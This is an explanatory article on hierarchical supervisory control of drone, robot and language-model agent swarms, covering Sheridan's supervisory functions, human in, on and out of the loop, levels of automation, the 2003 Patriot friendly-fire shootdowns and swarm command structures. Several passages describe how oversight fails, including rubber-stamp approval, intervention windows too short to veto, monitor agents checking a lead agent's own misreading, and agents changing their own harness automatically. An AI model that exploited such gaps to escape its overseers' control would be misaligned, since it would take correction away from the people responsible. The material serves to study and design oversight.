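# Hierarchical supervisory control of autonomous agent swarms

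## What supervisory control of a swarm means

Hierarchical supervisory control is a way of directing many machines or programs at once through levels of command. A person or program sets goals for the level below, monitors the feedback and intervenes occasionally, while the level below works out the details. Engineers developed the idea for remote-controlled machines and now apply it to groups of drones and ground robots, and to groups of programs built on large language models.

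For example, an operator might survey a flooded district with forty drones. She outlines the district on a tablet, marks the hospital and two bridges as most important, forbids flight over the airfield and presses start. She never flies a drone herself, because each one picks its own route, avoids its neighbours and heads for ground the others have not yet covered. If the water rises in the north, she marks that area as important and the drones shift towards it.

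Each drone is an agent, meaning a robot or program that chooses its own actions towards a goal someone gave it. The forty together form a swarm, which means many agents working at once towards a common goal and coordinating at least partly among themselves. The person is the supervisor. A supervisor sets goals or limits for another party, watches it and can intervene. That other party is the subordinate. A program can also be a supervisor, either of drones or of other programs.

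*Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes a system that its developers took to field tests of OFFSET, a swarm programme of the US military research agency DARPA. The user marks regions of interest on a tablet, and the system turns the marks into a target for coverage. Each agent then keeps choosing actions that bring the swarm's coverage, averaged over time, closer to that target. If a hospital's grounds carry a quarter of the total weight, the swarm should spend about a quarter of its time there, and nobody has to decide which drone goes. The developers expected this to spare the operator from managing agents one by one, but they had not yet measured the effect. They were still planning an experiment on the mental load of a user who runs the swarm while doing another task.

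### Sheridan's five functions

Supervisory control means directing a system by setting goals, monitoring it and occasionally intervening, while the system handles moment-to-moment action. The engineer Thomas Sheridan did most to shape the concept. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) derive the term from an analogy with human staff. A manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results. More intelligent staff need less involvement from the manager.

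Supervisory control grew out of Sheridan's interest in the delayed radio links of space flight, and it was also applied early on to remote-controlled undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control these vehicles and their mechanical arms and sensors from a distance, and looked at what changes when the vehicle can do part of the work itself. An operator who steers an arm by hand over a delayed link has to move, wait for the picture and move again. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, Sheridan credits his 1967 paper with Ferrell with showing how to avoid this by having the person send an instruction and the machine on the spot do the sensing and correcting. This arrangement also helps when the link has no delay, because a gripper that is about to drop something needs a faster reaction than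 a distant human can supply. In a swarm, even if the radio link is instant, a person who attends to forty drones in turn will reach most of them late.

Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into five functions. In the survey they look like this:

1. Planning: the supervisor settles the goals, the limits and the general strategy. She decides which parts of the district matter most and what the batteries allow.
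2. Teaching, which Sheridan and Hennessy call instructing: she puts the plan into a form that the system can execute, here the outline, the marked places and the forbidden airfield.
3. Monitoring: she watches the automatic operation to see whether it is satisfactory, and makes small adjustments as it runs.
4. Intervening: she breaks into the automatic control to stop one task and start another, or to deal with an emergency by hand.
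5. Learning: she takes from the experience whatever will help her to plan better, for instance that drones lose contact behind a certain ridge.

These functions form loops. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) describes two in Sheridan's scheme. The inner loop runs from intervening back to teaching. For example, if the drones keep circling a crane, the supervisor steps in and sends a revised instruction. The outer loop runs from intervening through learning to planning, so that tomorrow's survey starts from a better plan. Sheridan and Hennessy drew three loops in 1984 because they also counted the small adjustments within monitoring, and they used "inner loop" only for those adjustments. The loops differ mainly in pace, with adjustments at very short intervals, new instructions at longer ones, and changes of plan at the longest.

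The number of functions is not always five. In a text on the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) website, Sheridan lists six, renaming teaching "programming" and listing diagnosing separately between monitoring and intervening. Diagnosis deserves separate treatment in a swarm. When forty drones drift east, the supervisor has to work out whether the cause is the wind, a faulty sensor, the rule that all of them follow or her own instruction, because each calls for a different intervention.

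The scheme also needs some adapting when the subordinates have more freedom. Sheridan had in mind systems that carry out goals or instructions a person has specified. AI coding agents, which plan and write software from a description of what someone wants, largely decide how to do the task themselves. Park and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers supervise such agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervise. The researchers identified seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing by hand, and updating assets (turning repeated guidance into something reusable). The sample is too small to show how common each habit is, and the sessions did not involve large swarms. But the study shows that a framework from the age of autopilots and industrial robots can still usefully describe how people supervise agents,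 provided that waiting and reviewing count as work.

The 1983 workshop on which Sheridan and Hennessy reported distinguished a strict and a loose sense of supervisory control. In the strict sense, the computer closes the control loop by sensing the results of its actions and correcting errors without the supervisor's input, as when a drone steers by its sensor readings. In the loose sense, the computer only expands a command into detailed actions or condenses data into a display, and does not react to what follows, as when a drone flies a stored track regardless of the wind. The distinction matters to anyone who relies on a console because, as Sheridan and Hennessy point out, a supervisor who sees and acts only through the computer may be unable to tell which kind she has.

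### Robot swarms and language-model swarms

Roboticists often use "swarm" in a narrower sense than the one defined above. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) describes swarm robots as coordinating through local control laws, under which each robot reacts to its own state and to what is near it, including its neighbours. No one specifies the swarm's overall behaviour, which emerges from these reactions.

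Kolling and colleagues give the example of Couzin's model of animal groups, in which each animal has three zones around it. It moves away from neighbours in the nearest zone (repulsion), lines up with those in the middle zone (orientation) and approaches those in the outermost zone (attraction). The group forms a loose swarm, a rotating ring or one of two kinds of parallel motion, depending on the radii of the zones and the starting conditions. The rules contain no instruction to form a ring, so a supervisor who wants one cannot simply order it from any single member.

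The robots in a multi-robot team, unlike those in a swarm, have explicit goals, make and execute individual and group plans, differ in ability and can take different roles. Several such robots can each search a separate part of a collapsed building for victims without coordinating at all, whereas a single member of a strict swarm probably could not do useful work alone. A swarm tolerates the loss of individual robots and grows easily, because its robots are interchangeable and none needs an overview. Kolling and colleagues acknowledge that the literature has not always distinguished the terms, and practical systems combine features of both. In the OFFSET system, the user explicitly sets coverage of the district as a goal, as in a team, while the division of the ground among the agents emerges as in a swarm.

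The other main kind of swarm consists of language-model agents. Each agent uses a large language model to read text, choose a next step and call software tools to carry it out. The agents coordinate by exchanging messages, usually in ordinary language. Many of these groups would not count as swarms under the roboticists' test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reserves the name for groups of many simple agents whose joint behaviour arises at a scale beyond their own reasoning, and distinguishes them from systems of a few complex agents. According to *Waggle* (2026), multi-agent systems built on language models organise themselves through roles, managers, routes and conversation graphs, which makes them much closer to a multi-robot team. The same paper tries the stricter design by training one local rule that every agent shares, aiming for coordination that does not change when the agents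 are renamed. In *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (2026), the core of swarm intelligence is the pooling of independent estimates, whereas work on language-model groups in the information-systems literature mostly concerns delegation and coordination.

*LLM-Powered Swarms* (Rahman, Schranz and Hayat, 2025) compares conventional implementations of two swarm algorithms, the flocking model Boids and an ant-colony method, with versions that use language-model agents in OpenAI's Swarm framework. The language models could imitate swarm-like dynamics, but their Boids run took about 300 times as much computation time as the conventional one. The exact ratio reflects the models and hardware of mid-2025, but the mismatch is more general, because Boids requires each agent to do a little arithmetic many times over, and language models do arithmetic inefficiently. They are more useful for tasks that nobody can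 reduce to a short local rule.

How a supervisor can control a swarm depends on where its plan is held. In a strict robot swarm, no member holds the plan, so there is no message to intercept or leader to correct, and the supervisor has to work through the robots' rules or surroundings. In a language-model swarm, the plan is largely in text, which a supervisor can read if she has time. Any agent that receives the text can also act on it, alter it and pass it on, along with any mistakes it contains.

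### What travels down and what travels up

A hierarchy places levels of control between the person and the action. Sheridan and Hennessy describe at least two levels, each with its own computer. The upper computer exchanges information with the human supervisor, and the lower one, close to the task, runs the machinery. One supervisor with one upper computer can serve many lower ones. They add that the structure may repeat, with further levels of computers supervising computers. In the survey, the tablet might pass the outline of the district to four group leaders, each of which divides its quarter among ten drones.

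Goals and limits travel down this structure, and reports travel up. Sheridan's list of what the human passes to a remote robot includes goals, constraints, plans, contingencies, assumptions, suggestions and orders. The robot reports its accomplishments, difficulties and concerns, and sends raw sensor data only on request. The limits that travel down are those the supervisor imposes, such as the ban on the airfield. A subordinate also has limits on what it can do, such as the forty minutes left in a battery, and it has to report these before the supervisor can send down a sensible plan.

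The levels also help explain why and how any single action happens. For example, drone 14 turns west because its group leader, one level up, assigned it the western strip, and it makes the turn using its motors and autopilot, one level down. Sheridan and Hennessy take this view of goals and means from earlier work by Rasmussen and Lind.

A supervisor cannot follow every event, let alone weigh all of them. Sheridan and Hennessy therefore want the system to give her all the information a decision needs and no more, in the most understandable form. It should also alert her to failures and suggest courses of action, or at least lay out their likely results. Each of these services omits some information. The workshop's experts warned that activity at other levels is only loosely tied to the supervisor's own and is therefore hidden from her. This is efficient in normal operation but makes the state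 of the system very hard to assess in abnormal conditions. They also conjectured, without experimental evidence, that more levels raise the chance of losing control through a wrong command, unless subordinates interpret global commands in the light of local conditions.

### Assigning work and checking work

The word supervisor covers two jobs, assigning work and checking it. Assigning means choosing the goal, splitting it up and telling each subordinate what to do. Checking means watching what subordinates do, comparing it with what they should do, and correcting or stopping them. In Sheridan's cycle, planning and teaching are part of assigning, monitoring and intervening are part of checking, and learning means using the results of checking in the next assignment. Sheridan describes one person doing all of this, but the cycle doesn't require that.

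Kolling and colleagues give three reasons to keep a human operator with a swarm that can run by itself. The operator can convey a change of intent when the mission changes, which is assigning. The operator can also recognise and make up for the automation's shortcomings, which is checking. Finally, the operator may have information that the swarm lacks, which helps with both tasks. For example, an operator who learns that a road is closed can change the assignment, and one who learns that a sensor is faulty can rely less on its reports.

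Organisations split these jobs among people when the swarm gets large. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how one OFFSET team organised itself over five large field experiments with a mixed swarm of cheap ground and air vehicles. The swarm commander defined the objectives, turned them into a mission plan and changed the plan as the mission went on, but did "not directly command the swarm". The team had a separate swarm operator and a swarm health engineer. Computers can also do some of the jobs. Sheridan and Hennessy observed that systems differ greatly in which functions the human performs and which the computer does. In a nuclear power plant of their day, electronics monitored the plant and triggered the emergency safeguards in extreme cases, but did not assign tasks to anyone. The human supervisor took the follow-up actions and managed the milder failures.

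Software swarms make the same division between programs. A lead agent splits a task and assigns the parts, while a monitor agent watches other agents and corrects, blocks or reports them but does not assign their work. Developers in the online discussions that Park and colleagues examined were already passing some of their supervisory work to other agents.

Whoever assigns work needs to understand the task and know what each subordinate can do. Whoever checks it needs to see the subordinates' actions, have a standard to judge them against, and have enough time and authority to intervene. That time and authority depend on whether an action waits for approval (human in the loop), goes ahead unless someone stops it (human on the loop), or runs where nobody can stop it (human out of the loop). Combining the two jobs saves a level of hierarchy, but a lead agent that misread the goal will check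 its workers' results against its own misreading and find them correct. A separate checker can catch that error only if it learned the original goal from something other than the lead agent's summary.

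## Human in, on and out of the loop

The loop is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that each drone repeats. Suppose one of the forty drones over the flooded district spots a person on a roof and prepares to drop a life vest. Whether the supervisor is in, on or out of the loop depends on what happens if she does nothing.

- If she is in the loop, the drone waits and the vest stays on board.
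- If she is on the loop, the drone drops the vest, though she could have stopped it.
- If she is out of the loop, the drone drops the vest, and nothing she did at that point could have stopped it.

The test concerns what happens when the supervisor does nothing, because a supervisor of forty drones does nothing about most of their actions. She may be looking at another part of the map, she may be unsure, or the radio link may have failed. If the link fails, a drone that needs approval keeps the vest, while a drone that acts unless vetoed drops it, and nobody can veto the drop.

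### Where the terms come from

Engineers had long used "in the loop" for simulations that include a live person, but the set of three terms belongs to the debate on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argued for a ban on weapons that select and attack targets on their own, divided weapons into human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop. Many later writers use its definitions. It presented the division as already common and quoted a US Air Force prediction that people would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions.

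Real weapons are often hard to classify in these terms. C-RAM is an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. Human Rights Watch cites a US Army publication in which a human operator certifies the target, which would put the operator in the loop. It also cites Peter Singer, a writer on robotic warfare, who says that the operator has only a veto and half a second to use it. The operator of the German Mantis system "only has to monitor", and Human Rights Watch could not establish whether the operator could also override the system, without which the operator would be out of the loop.

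Waiting for approval is also not always the safe default. Israel's Iron Dome recommends a response to an incoming rocket within a split second, and the operator must immediately decide whether to give the command to fire. Because the operator is in the loop, the rocket lands if the operator does nothing.

Official terms group these systems differently. Human Rights Watch (2013) compared its vocabulary with that of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons, and found that the directive's "autonomous weapon system" includes weapons with a human supervisor who can stop them. The phrase in an American document therefore does not necessarily mean that no human can intervene.

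Drone engineers use "on the loop" more loosely, for a general way of working. In *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020), humans on the loop set goals and supervise while the drones make their own decisions, though some decisions still require a person's confirmation.

Writers on AI coding agents have moved further from the military meaning. In *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, Morris (2026) places a developer in the loop if they inspect each line an agent writes, and outside it if they leave the agent to build the software. A developer on the loop improves the agent's harness, meaning the specifications, quality checks and guidance that govern its work. If the code is bad, a developer in the loop corrects it, while one on the loop changes the harness that produced it. Being on the loop in this sense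 does not imply watching the agent, ready to stop it.

### Levels of automation

The three positions are a coarse version of an older scale. In their 1978 report on undersea vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank set out ten levels of automation, which later authors usually give in roughly this form:

1. The computer offers no help, and the person decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
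3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

The person is in the loop at level 5 and on the loop at level 6. She is also in the loop at levels 1 to 4, where she has less help and nothing happens until she acts. From level 7 upwards the computer acts before it tells anyone, which usually leaves her out of the loop, unless the action takes long enough that she may still be able to call it back, as with a long flight. In the 1978 list, the computer at level 6 informed the person in plenty of time to stop it, but in the later version it gives her only a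 restricted time.

A single number cannot show that a machine does nearly all of the sensing but makes none of the decisions. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore gives separate levels to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. In the flood survey, the drones might photograph roofs without approval and use software to mark probable survivors, which puts sensing and analysis high on the scale. The decision to drop a vest might be at level 5. Once the supervisor approves, the drone flies the approach by itself, so action is also high on the scale.

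"A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation" proposes choosing each level of automation first by its effects on the person, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong outcome. It also separates analysis from decision. The phrase "in the loop" obscures that distinction, because a supervisor can make the decision and still depend entirely on the machine's analysis. If the software marks a chimney as a survivor and she sees only the mark, requiring her approval does very little to catch the error.

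### The intervention window

A veto also needs time. The intervention window is the time between the first sign of an action and the moment it can no longer be undone or stopped. A person is effectively on the loop only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to transmit < intervention window.

Suppose a drone mistakes a greenhouse roof for open ground and starts to land. It will hit the glass 10 seconds after the first sign of the descent. The supervisor needs 4 seconds to notice, 5 to decide that something is wrong and choose a response, and 2 for her order to reach the drone and take effect. That adds up to 11 seconds, so the drone breaks the glass one second before her order takes effect. Her stop button works and she presses it, but she has no effective veto over this action.

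The designer can add an alarm that cuts noticing time to 2 seconds, which brings the total to 9, or slow the descent to lengthen the window. If neither is possible, the drone can hover above the roof until someone approves the landing, which puts the supervisor in the loop. Even with the alarm, the margin is only one second, and people and radio links are sometimes slower than usual, so the designer has to compare the window with a slow response, not an average one.

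Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, treats the delay between failure and correction as a central element of risk. He calls being able to grab the wheel of a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic an "illusion of control", especially for an inattentive driver, but the wheel and brake can be a real safeguard when the car is slow and the driver is attentive. Stock trading leaves even less time to react, and Scharre says on the 80,000 Hours podcast that people cannot possibly intervene there within milliseconds.

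In Scharre's account, a human supervisor often learns of a failure only after it has happened, but can still act as a fail-safe by limiting the damage that follows. For example, a supervisor who loses one drone to a greenhouse can keep the others away from greenhouses. This works less well in a swarm of identical machines, because a software flaw in one is likely to be in all of them. If forty drones begin the same mistaken landing within a few seconds, the supervisor has no later damage to prevent. Scharre therefore wants militaries to consider the total damage that all weapons of one type could do before anyone corrects the flaw.

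### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, is the best-documented case of supervised automatic fire. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. Changing from semi-automatic to automatic mode therefore moves the crew from in the loop to on the loop. The operator can still intervene after launch by aborting the missile in flight.

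Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an anti-missile system built for nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower and more crowded airspace, where targets are easier to misidentify. The Army initially advised leaving the automatic mode off. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for the semi-automatic mode, and the Army came to rely on the automatic mode after using it against Iraqi Scuds in 1991.

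During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports the RAF inquiry's findings. The Patriot computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic identification query, most likely because its transponder had lost power without warning the crew. The soldiers had about a minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

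The inquiry found many contributing causes. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were far too broad for the threat from Iraq. The crew's training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but gave them little practice in spotting false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace. The American investigation was easier on the crew, finding that they had fired within the existing rules and without negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

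The Tornado is a doubtful example of automatic fire, because the Ministry of Defence says that the crew launched the missile. On that account, people made the wrong decision because the machine's analysis misled them. The ministry also calls the battery "autonomous", but means that it lacked direct links to its headquarters.

The later loss of a US Navy F/A-18 fits the description better. After the Tornado loss, as Hawley recounts, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left Patriot in automatic mode but had the units put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the units below him were in automatic mode.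 The first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, but the missile's seeker detected the F/A-18, and the pilot died.

By this test, standby had kept the director in the loop, because no missile would launch if he did nothing. His order removed that protection and put him on the loop without his realising it. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers the recommendation unwarranted and attributes it to hindsight bias. He also doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18.

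Inquiries also examined the wider system, not only the individuals involved. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine threatening missiles, at least eight of them successfully. But coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights in the same airspace, and about 60 Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error could kill someone. The Board found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic", which suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to airspace full of friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator oversight and control.

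Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, expresses the same record as a rate, with two of the eleven engagements by US units, or 18 per cent, hitting friendly aircraft. He also quotes the Army inquiry's finding that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". He traces the errors to years of decisions by designers, trainers and commanders.

As an immediate remedy after the second shootdown, the Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only with its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time for that, so the decision in effect removed Patriot from combat. No further missiles arrived to test the rule. Approval, like a veto, has a deadline, and if it comes too late the system fails to act when it should.

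### Several positions at once

Patriot's switch covered nearly the whole engagement, and Hawley complains that the automatic mode was mostly all or nothing. A designer can instead put the supervisor in, on or out of the loop separately for each kind of decision. In the flood survey, the same drone may need all three arrangements within a minute. When it swerves to avoid a neighbour, there is no time for anyone to object, so the supervisor is out of the loop. She is on the loop if the drone announces that it will leave its strip to inspect a bridge and goes unless she objects. She is in the loop for a drop over a crowd, which can wait for her approval.

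Agrawal and colleagues use permissions to set what a drone may do without human confirmation. In their river-rescue system, a drone's vision software looks for people in the water. A drone with the right permission starts tracking a likely victim and tells the other drones, while a drone without it must first ask a person to confirm the sighting. The responders can change permissions during the mission. They might grant more to a drone that has classified objects accurately, and withdraw them in weather its vision software was not trained for.

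A drone normally flies home when its battery runs low, but a responder can forbid this while the drone does something critical. For a sailor overboard with no other help nearby, the US Navy discussed having the drone stay, land in the water and act as a beacon. A person might then need to restore the normal return. Agrawal and colleagues derived their model from such scenarios and then applied it to a building fire. Their work shows that the vocabulary can describe real missions, but it does not show how reliably people would manage the permissions under pressure.

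A supervisor's position can also change without anyone changing a setting. Scharre gives the example of a thermostat that its owner can adjust by phone. It is supervised while the owner is looking at it and otherwise runs alone. A drone supervisor may be on the loop for the drone she is watching and out of the loop for the other thirty-nine, unless an alarm alerts her to one of them in time. The console therefore must show which decisions need her input, which will go ahead without her and how long she has to act. The tactical director's mistake over the F/A-18 was partly about these same points.

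### A seat or a power

Critics object that the labels describe a person's position relative to the loop but not what she can change. Human Rights Watch accepted part of this objection from the start by counting an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if its supervision is so limited that the person is effectively out of the loop. Hawley complains that developers and commanders claim to have positive human control when they have little more than "a warm body" at the control station. In his experience, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Long hours of watching also wear down attention, so people take longer to notice a problem than any specification assumes.

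The objection applies to approval as well as to vetoes. Scharre treats a person in the loop as a natural fail-safe, but he assumes that she can make an informed decision rather than give "merely pro forma approval". The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had to judge the aircraft by a radar symbol that wrongly marked it as a missile.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the US policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that on-the-loop oversight becomes rubber-stamping under realistic conditions. It proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and exclusions for time-critical defensive systems. This would rule out Singer's half-second veto in principle, although the exclusions would probably cover C-RAM. But the supervisor in the greenhouse example needed five seconds for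 the decision alone and eleven in all, and the Patriot crew had about a minute and still fired on a friendly aircraft. A minimum time addresses one reason a veto can be meaningless, but not bad information or excessive trust. ARI also wants systems to meet standards for robustness and explainability before the military buys them, which would partly address those problems.

Hawley's answer is what he calls prudent use, which requires crews to accept that the system makes mistakes, learn from experience when to trust it, and practice difficult cases at length. He does not want operators to have to approve every shot, because a mass missile attack would overwhelm them. His view implies that whether a human should be in, on or out of the loop depends on the situation and the crew's ability, so these labels alone cannot show that a system is under control.

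Others would move the person above the loop, where she decides what the system may do, under which conditions and with which checks, and leaves individual actions to it. The European Commission's expert group on AI called a similar position "human in command" in its 2019 ethics guidelines. Morris proposes much the same role for software developers but calls it "on the loop". He argues that agents write code faster than people can inspect it, so a developer who insists on checking each line becomes a bottleneck. He would have developers improve the tests instead, since that improves everything the agents write afterwards.

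A person above the loop has real power over future actions and doesn't need to react within seconds, which answers the objection that the human role is empty. But she is out of the loop for an action already under way unless she also keeps a veto that she has time to use. That matters less for code that can wait in a test stage than for launching a missile or deleting a database. Agents may also take over some of the work above the loop. Morris expects developers to have agents propose improvements to the harness, and eventually to let some of those changes take effect automatically. He concedes that for standard, frequent kinds of work, this might end up looking much like humans out of the loop.

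## How commands are organised in robot swarms

A swarm needs a way to divide a whole job among its members, as well as a rule for how much power the supervisor has over a single action (in, on or out of the loop). How the job is divided affects whom the supervisor must reach to change the plan, and what happens when a machine or a radio link fails. In *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II* (2014), Scharre predicted that militaries that work out the command structures, doctrine and training for swarms will have a significant advantage. In *Commanding the Swarm* (2015), he describes four structures, from most to least centralised: central control, hierarchy, consensus and emergent coordination.

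### Four structures for one search

Suppose that the flood survey grows to 60 drones and that the district has 240 blocks, each of which some drone has to photograph.

Under central control, every drone reports to one planner, which directs each drone where to go next. The planner is usually a computer on the ground, but UNIDIR (2020), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes a version in which one robot is the planner and the others collaborate only through it. If drone 7 has fallen behind on a large warehouse while drone 8 sits idle next door, drone 8 can help only after the planner has received drone 7's report and sent a new order. The planner has a view of the whole district, so it can quickly find a good way to divide the work, and the drones can be simple. But if each of the 60 drones reports once a second, the planner has to handle 60 reports a second, and that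 load grows with every drone the rescuers add.

In a hierarchy, the 60 drones might form six squads of ten. The top controller gives each squad leader a sector of 40 blocks, and the leader divides the sector among its nine followers and itself. The top controller now exchanges messages with only six drones, and a leader can send help to the warehouse without permission. Drones on opposite sides of a sector boundary can't help each other as easily, because their two leaders have to arrange it. Scharre notes that central and hierarchical planning both need high bandwidth to send data to a central source and instructions back out.

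With consensus, the drones divide the work among themselves by voting or by auction. In an auction, a drone announces a free block, the others bid the flying time they would need to reach it, and the lowest bidder takes it. A bid is only a few numbers, so Scharre suggests this method for low-bandwidth links. It takes longer if each drone's radio reaches only its neighbours, because bids must then be relayed across the swarm before all the drones agree on the winner.

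In emergent coordination, which defines a swarm in roboticists' strict sense, each drone follows only local rules, such as keeping its distance from other drones and heading for ground that looks unsearched. The drones may watch each other, as birds in a flock do, or leave marks in the environment, as termites do when they build. Biologists call the second method stigmergy. A drone could drop a coloured marker on each roof it has checked. Ant colonies find the shortest route to food in a similar way, but Scharre points out that they may need many iterations. In a flood, those iterations use up flying time, and the drones might visit some blocks three times before reaching others.

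The structures also fail differently. In their simplest form, without backup plans, the results would be roughly these:

| Structure | A controller or leader fails | One drone loses its radio link | Jamming blocks all radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central control | No drone gets a new block | The planner gives the drone's blocks to others | All 60 drones have only their last orders |
| Hierarchy | Without its leader, one squad stalls; without the top controller, squads finish their sectors but nobody rebalances the work | The squad leader gives the drone's blocks to others | Each drone has only its last orders |
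| Consensus | There is no leader to lose, and the others auction a failed drone's blocks | The drone cannot bid, and may repeat another's work | Drones finish the blocks they have won but cannot agree on new ones |
| Emergent coordination | There is no leader to lose, and neighbours spread into the gap | Nothing changes if the drones coordinate by sight | The search goes on, but the supervisor cannot redirect it |

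As Scharre observes, an enemy cannot cripple or hijack a whole swarm at once if the swarm has no central controller, though the enemy may still capture parts of it. Air University's *Designing for Doctrine* warns about the opposite design, in which drones constantly exchange data and may become unable to function without updates. The drones in the last row can keep searching when jamming cuts them off, but nobody can supervise them then, which is when conditions have changed most.

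Decentralised swarms have other drawbacks. According to a comparison in Europhysics News (2026), they are highly scalable in principle, but interactions among the drones make scaling complex in practice. They also need more intelligence on board. Scharre adds that their specific actions may not be predictable in advance. In a rescue, this may not matter when the question is which drone photographs which roof, but it does matter when a drone could stray over the airfield.

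Scharre thinks the best structure depends on factors such as how capable the drones are for the task, how fast conditions change, how reliable the links are and how much damage a poor solution would do. He also suggests mixing structures. Researchers who built software agents for strategy games assigned one set of agents to the tactics of each squad, another to the movement of several squads and a third to the overall plan. Similarly, drones over the district could use local rules to avoid each other, a central program could assign the sectors, and the supervisor could decide which neighbourhoods come first.

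### Four ways to steer a swarm

The survey by Kolling and colleagues distinguishes four ways to steer a swarm that has no central plan to change.

The first method is to choose a behaviour. The operator switches the swarm between algorithms from a library, for example for spreading out, gathering or moving in one direction. Between switches the robots avoid obstacles and coordinate by themselves, so this method needs little communication. The operator must know what each behaviour will lead to and when to order it. A swarm sometimes does better if the operator leaves it alone for a while before giving an order, an effect called neglect benevolence. People can learn some of this. In one experiment in the survey, operators had to decide whether a scattered swarm would cover more ground by dispersing or by first gathering in one place, and their share of correct choices rose from 60 to 80 per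 cent over 50 trials.

An operator can also change parameters, the numbers in the rules that the robots already follow. In Couzin's model, for example, the operator could change the radii of the three zones. Whether a ring forms still depends on the robots' interactions, so the effect is indirect and hard to predict. One simulated system gives drones adjustable "personalities". An operator marks a region as likely to contain targets, and each drone's conformity setting affects whether it follows the suggestion. Its developers had not tested it with users. Kolling and colleagues found that designers usually set parameters before the mission and seldom leave them to the operator.

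The third method alters the environment, usually only in software. An operator can place a virtual pheromone, which is a mark that attracts or repels robots and slowly fades. They can also place a beacon that makes nearby robots adopt a certain behaviour. The robots' rules stay the same. The influence is tied to a place and lasts, so a mark on the hospital would also attract drones launched an hour later. In one simulation, operators used virtual pheromones to control up to 50,000 robots.

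Finally, an operator can control a few robots, usually called leaders, whose influence spreads through the rest. The operator may steer a leader continuously with a joystick or send it occasional messages. In one small study of swarms searching for radiation sources, the operator drove a single robot that pushed or directed its neighbours. These swarms did significantly better than fully autonomous ones.

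Leaders can influence their followers explicitly or tacitly. An explicit leader is recognisable, and its neighbours copy its heading. A tacit leader looks like every other robot and only shifts the average speed and heading that its neighbours follow. According to Kolling and colleagues, explicit leaders gave human operators better control. In later work, an algorithm picked several leaders and changed them as the communication network changed. Explicit leadership was again better overall, but tacit leadership worked better when sensing errors were large. This is probably because averaging over many neighbours reduces the effect of an error in sensing any one of them.

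### Selecting robots or placing beacons

Kolling, Sycara and colleagues (2013) tested two of these methods directly in *Human-Swarm Interaction*. They recruited 32 participants, mostly students, to control swarms of 50 to 200 simulated robots. The selection group drew a rectangle around some robots and gave them a behaviour. The other group placed beacons, and any robot within range of one adopted the beacon's behaviour. Both groups chose from the same seven behaviours. The robots had to find sources of information that appeared at random, collect what they could and relay it to a base station while keeping the network connected. Each participant trained for 25 minutes and then ran seven five-minute missions.

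With 100 robots, operators using selection scored 779 points on average, and those using beacons scored 627. The selection group gave more instructions (56 per mission against 39), but each instruction affected fewer robots (about 10 against 30). In the beacon group, operators whose instructions affected more robots tended to score worse. This may be because a badly placed beacon keeps misdirecting every robot that comes near until the operator removes it.

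The experimenters gave each robot weaker sensors and a shorter radio range in the larger swarms, so that the swarm's total capability stayed about the same. Scores still fell by about 0.8 points per added robot with selection and 1.5 with beacons, while autonomous swarms did about equally well at every size. This suggests that the difficulty came from instructing so many robots. The smallest swarms did slightly better with beacons, collecting 39 per cent of the available information against 37 per cent with selection.

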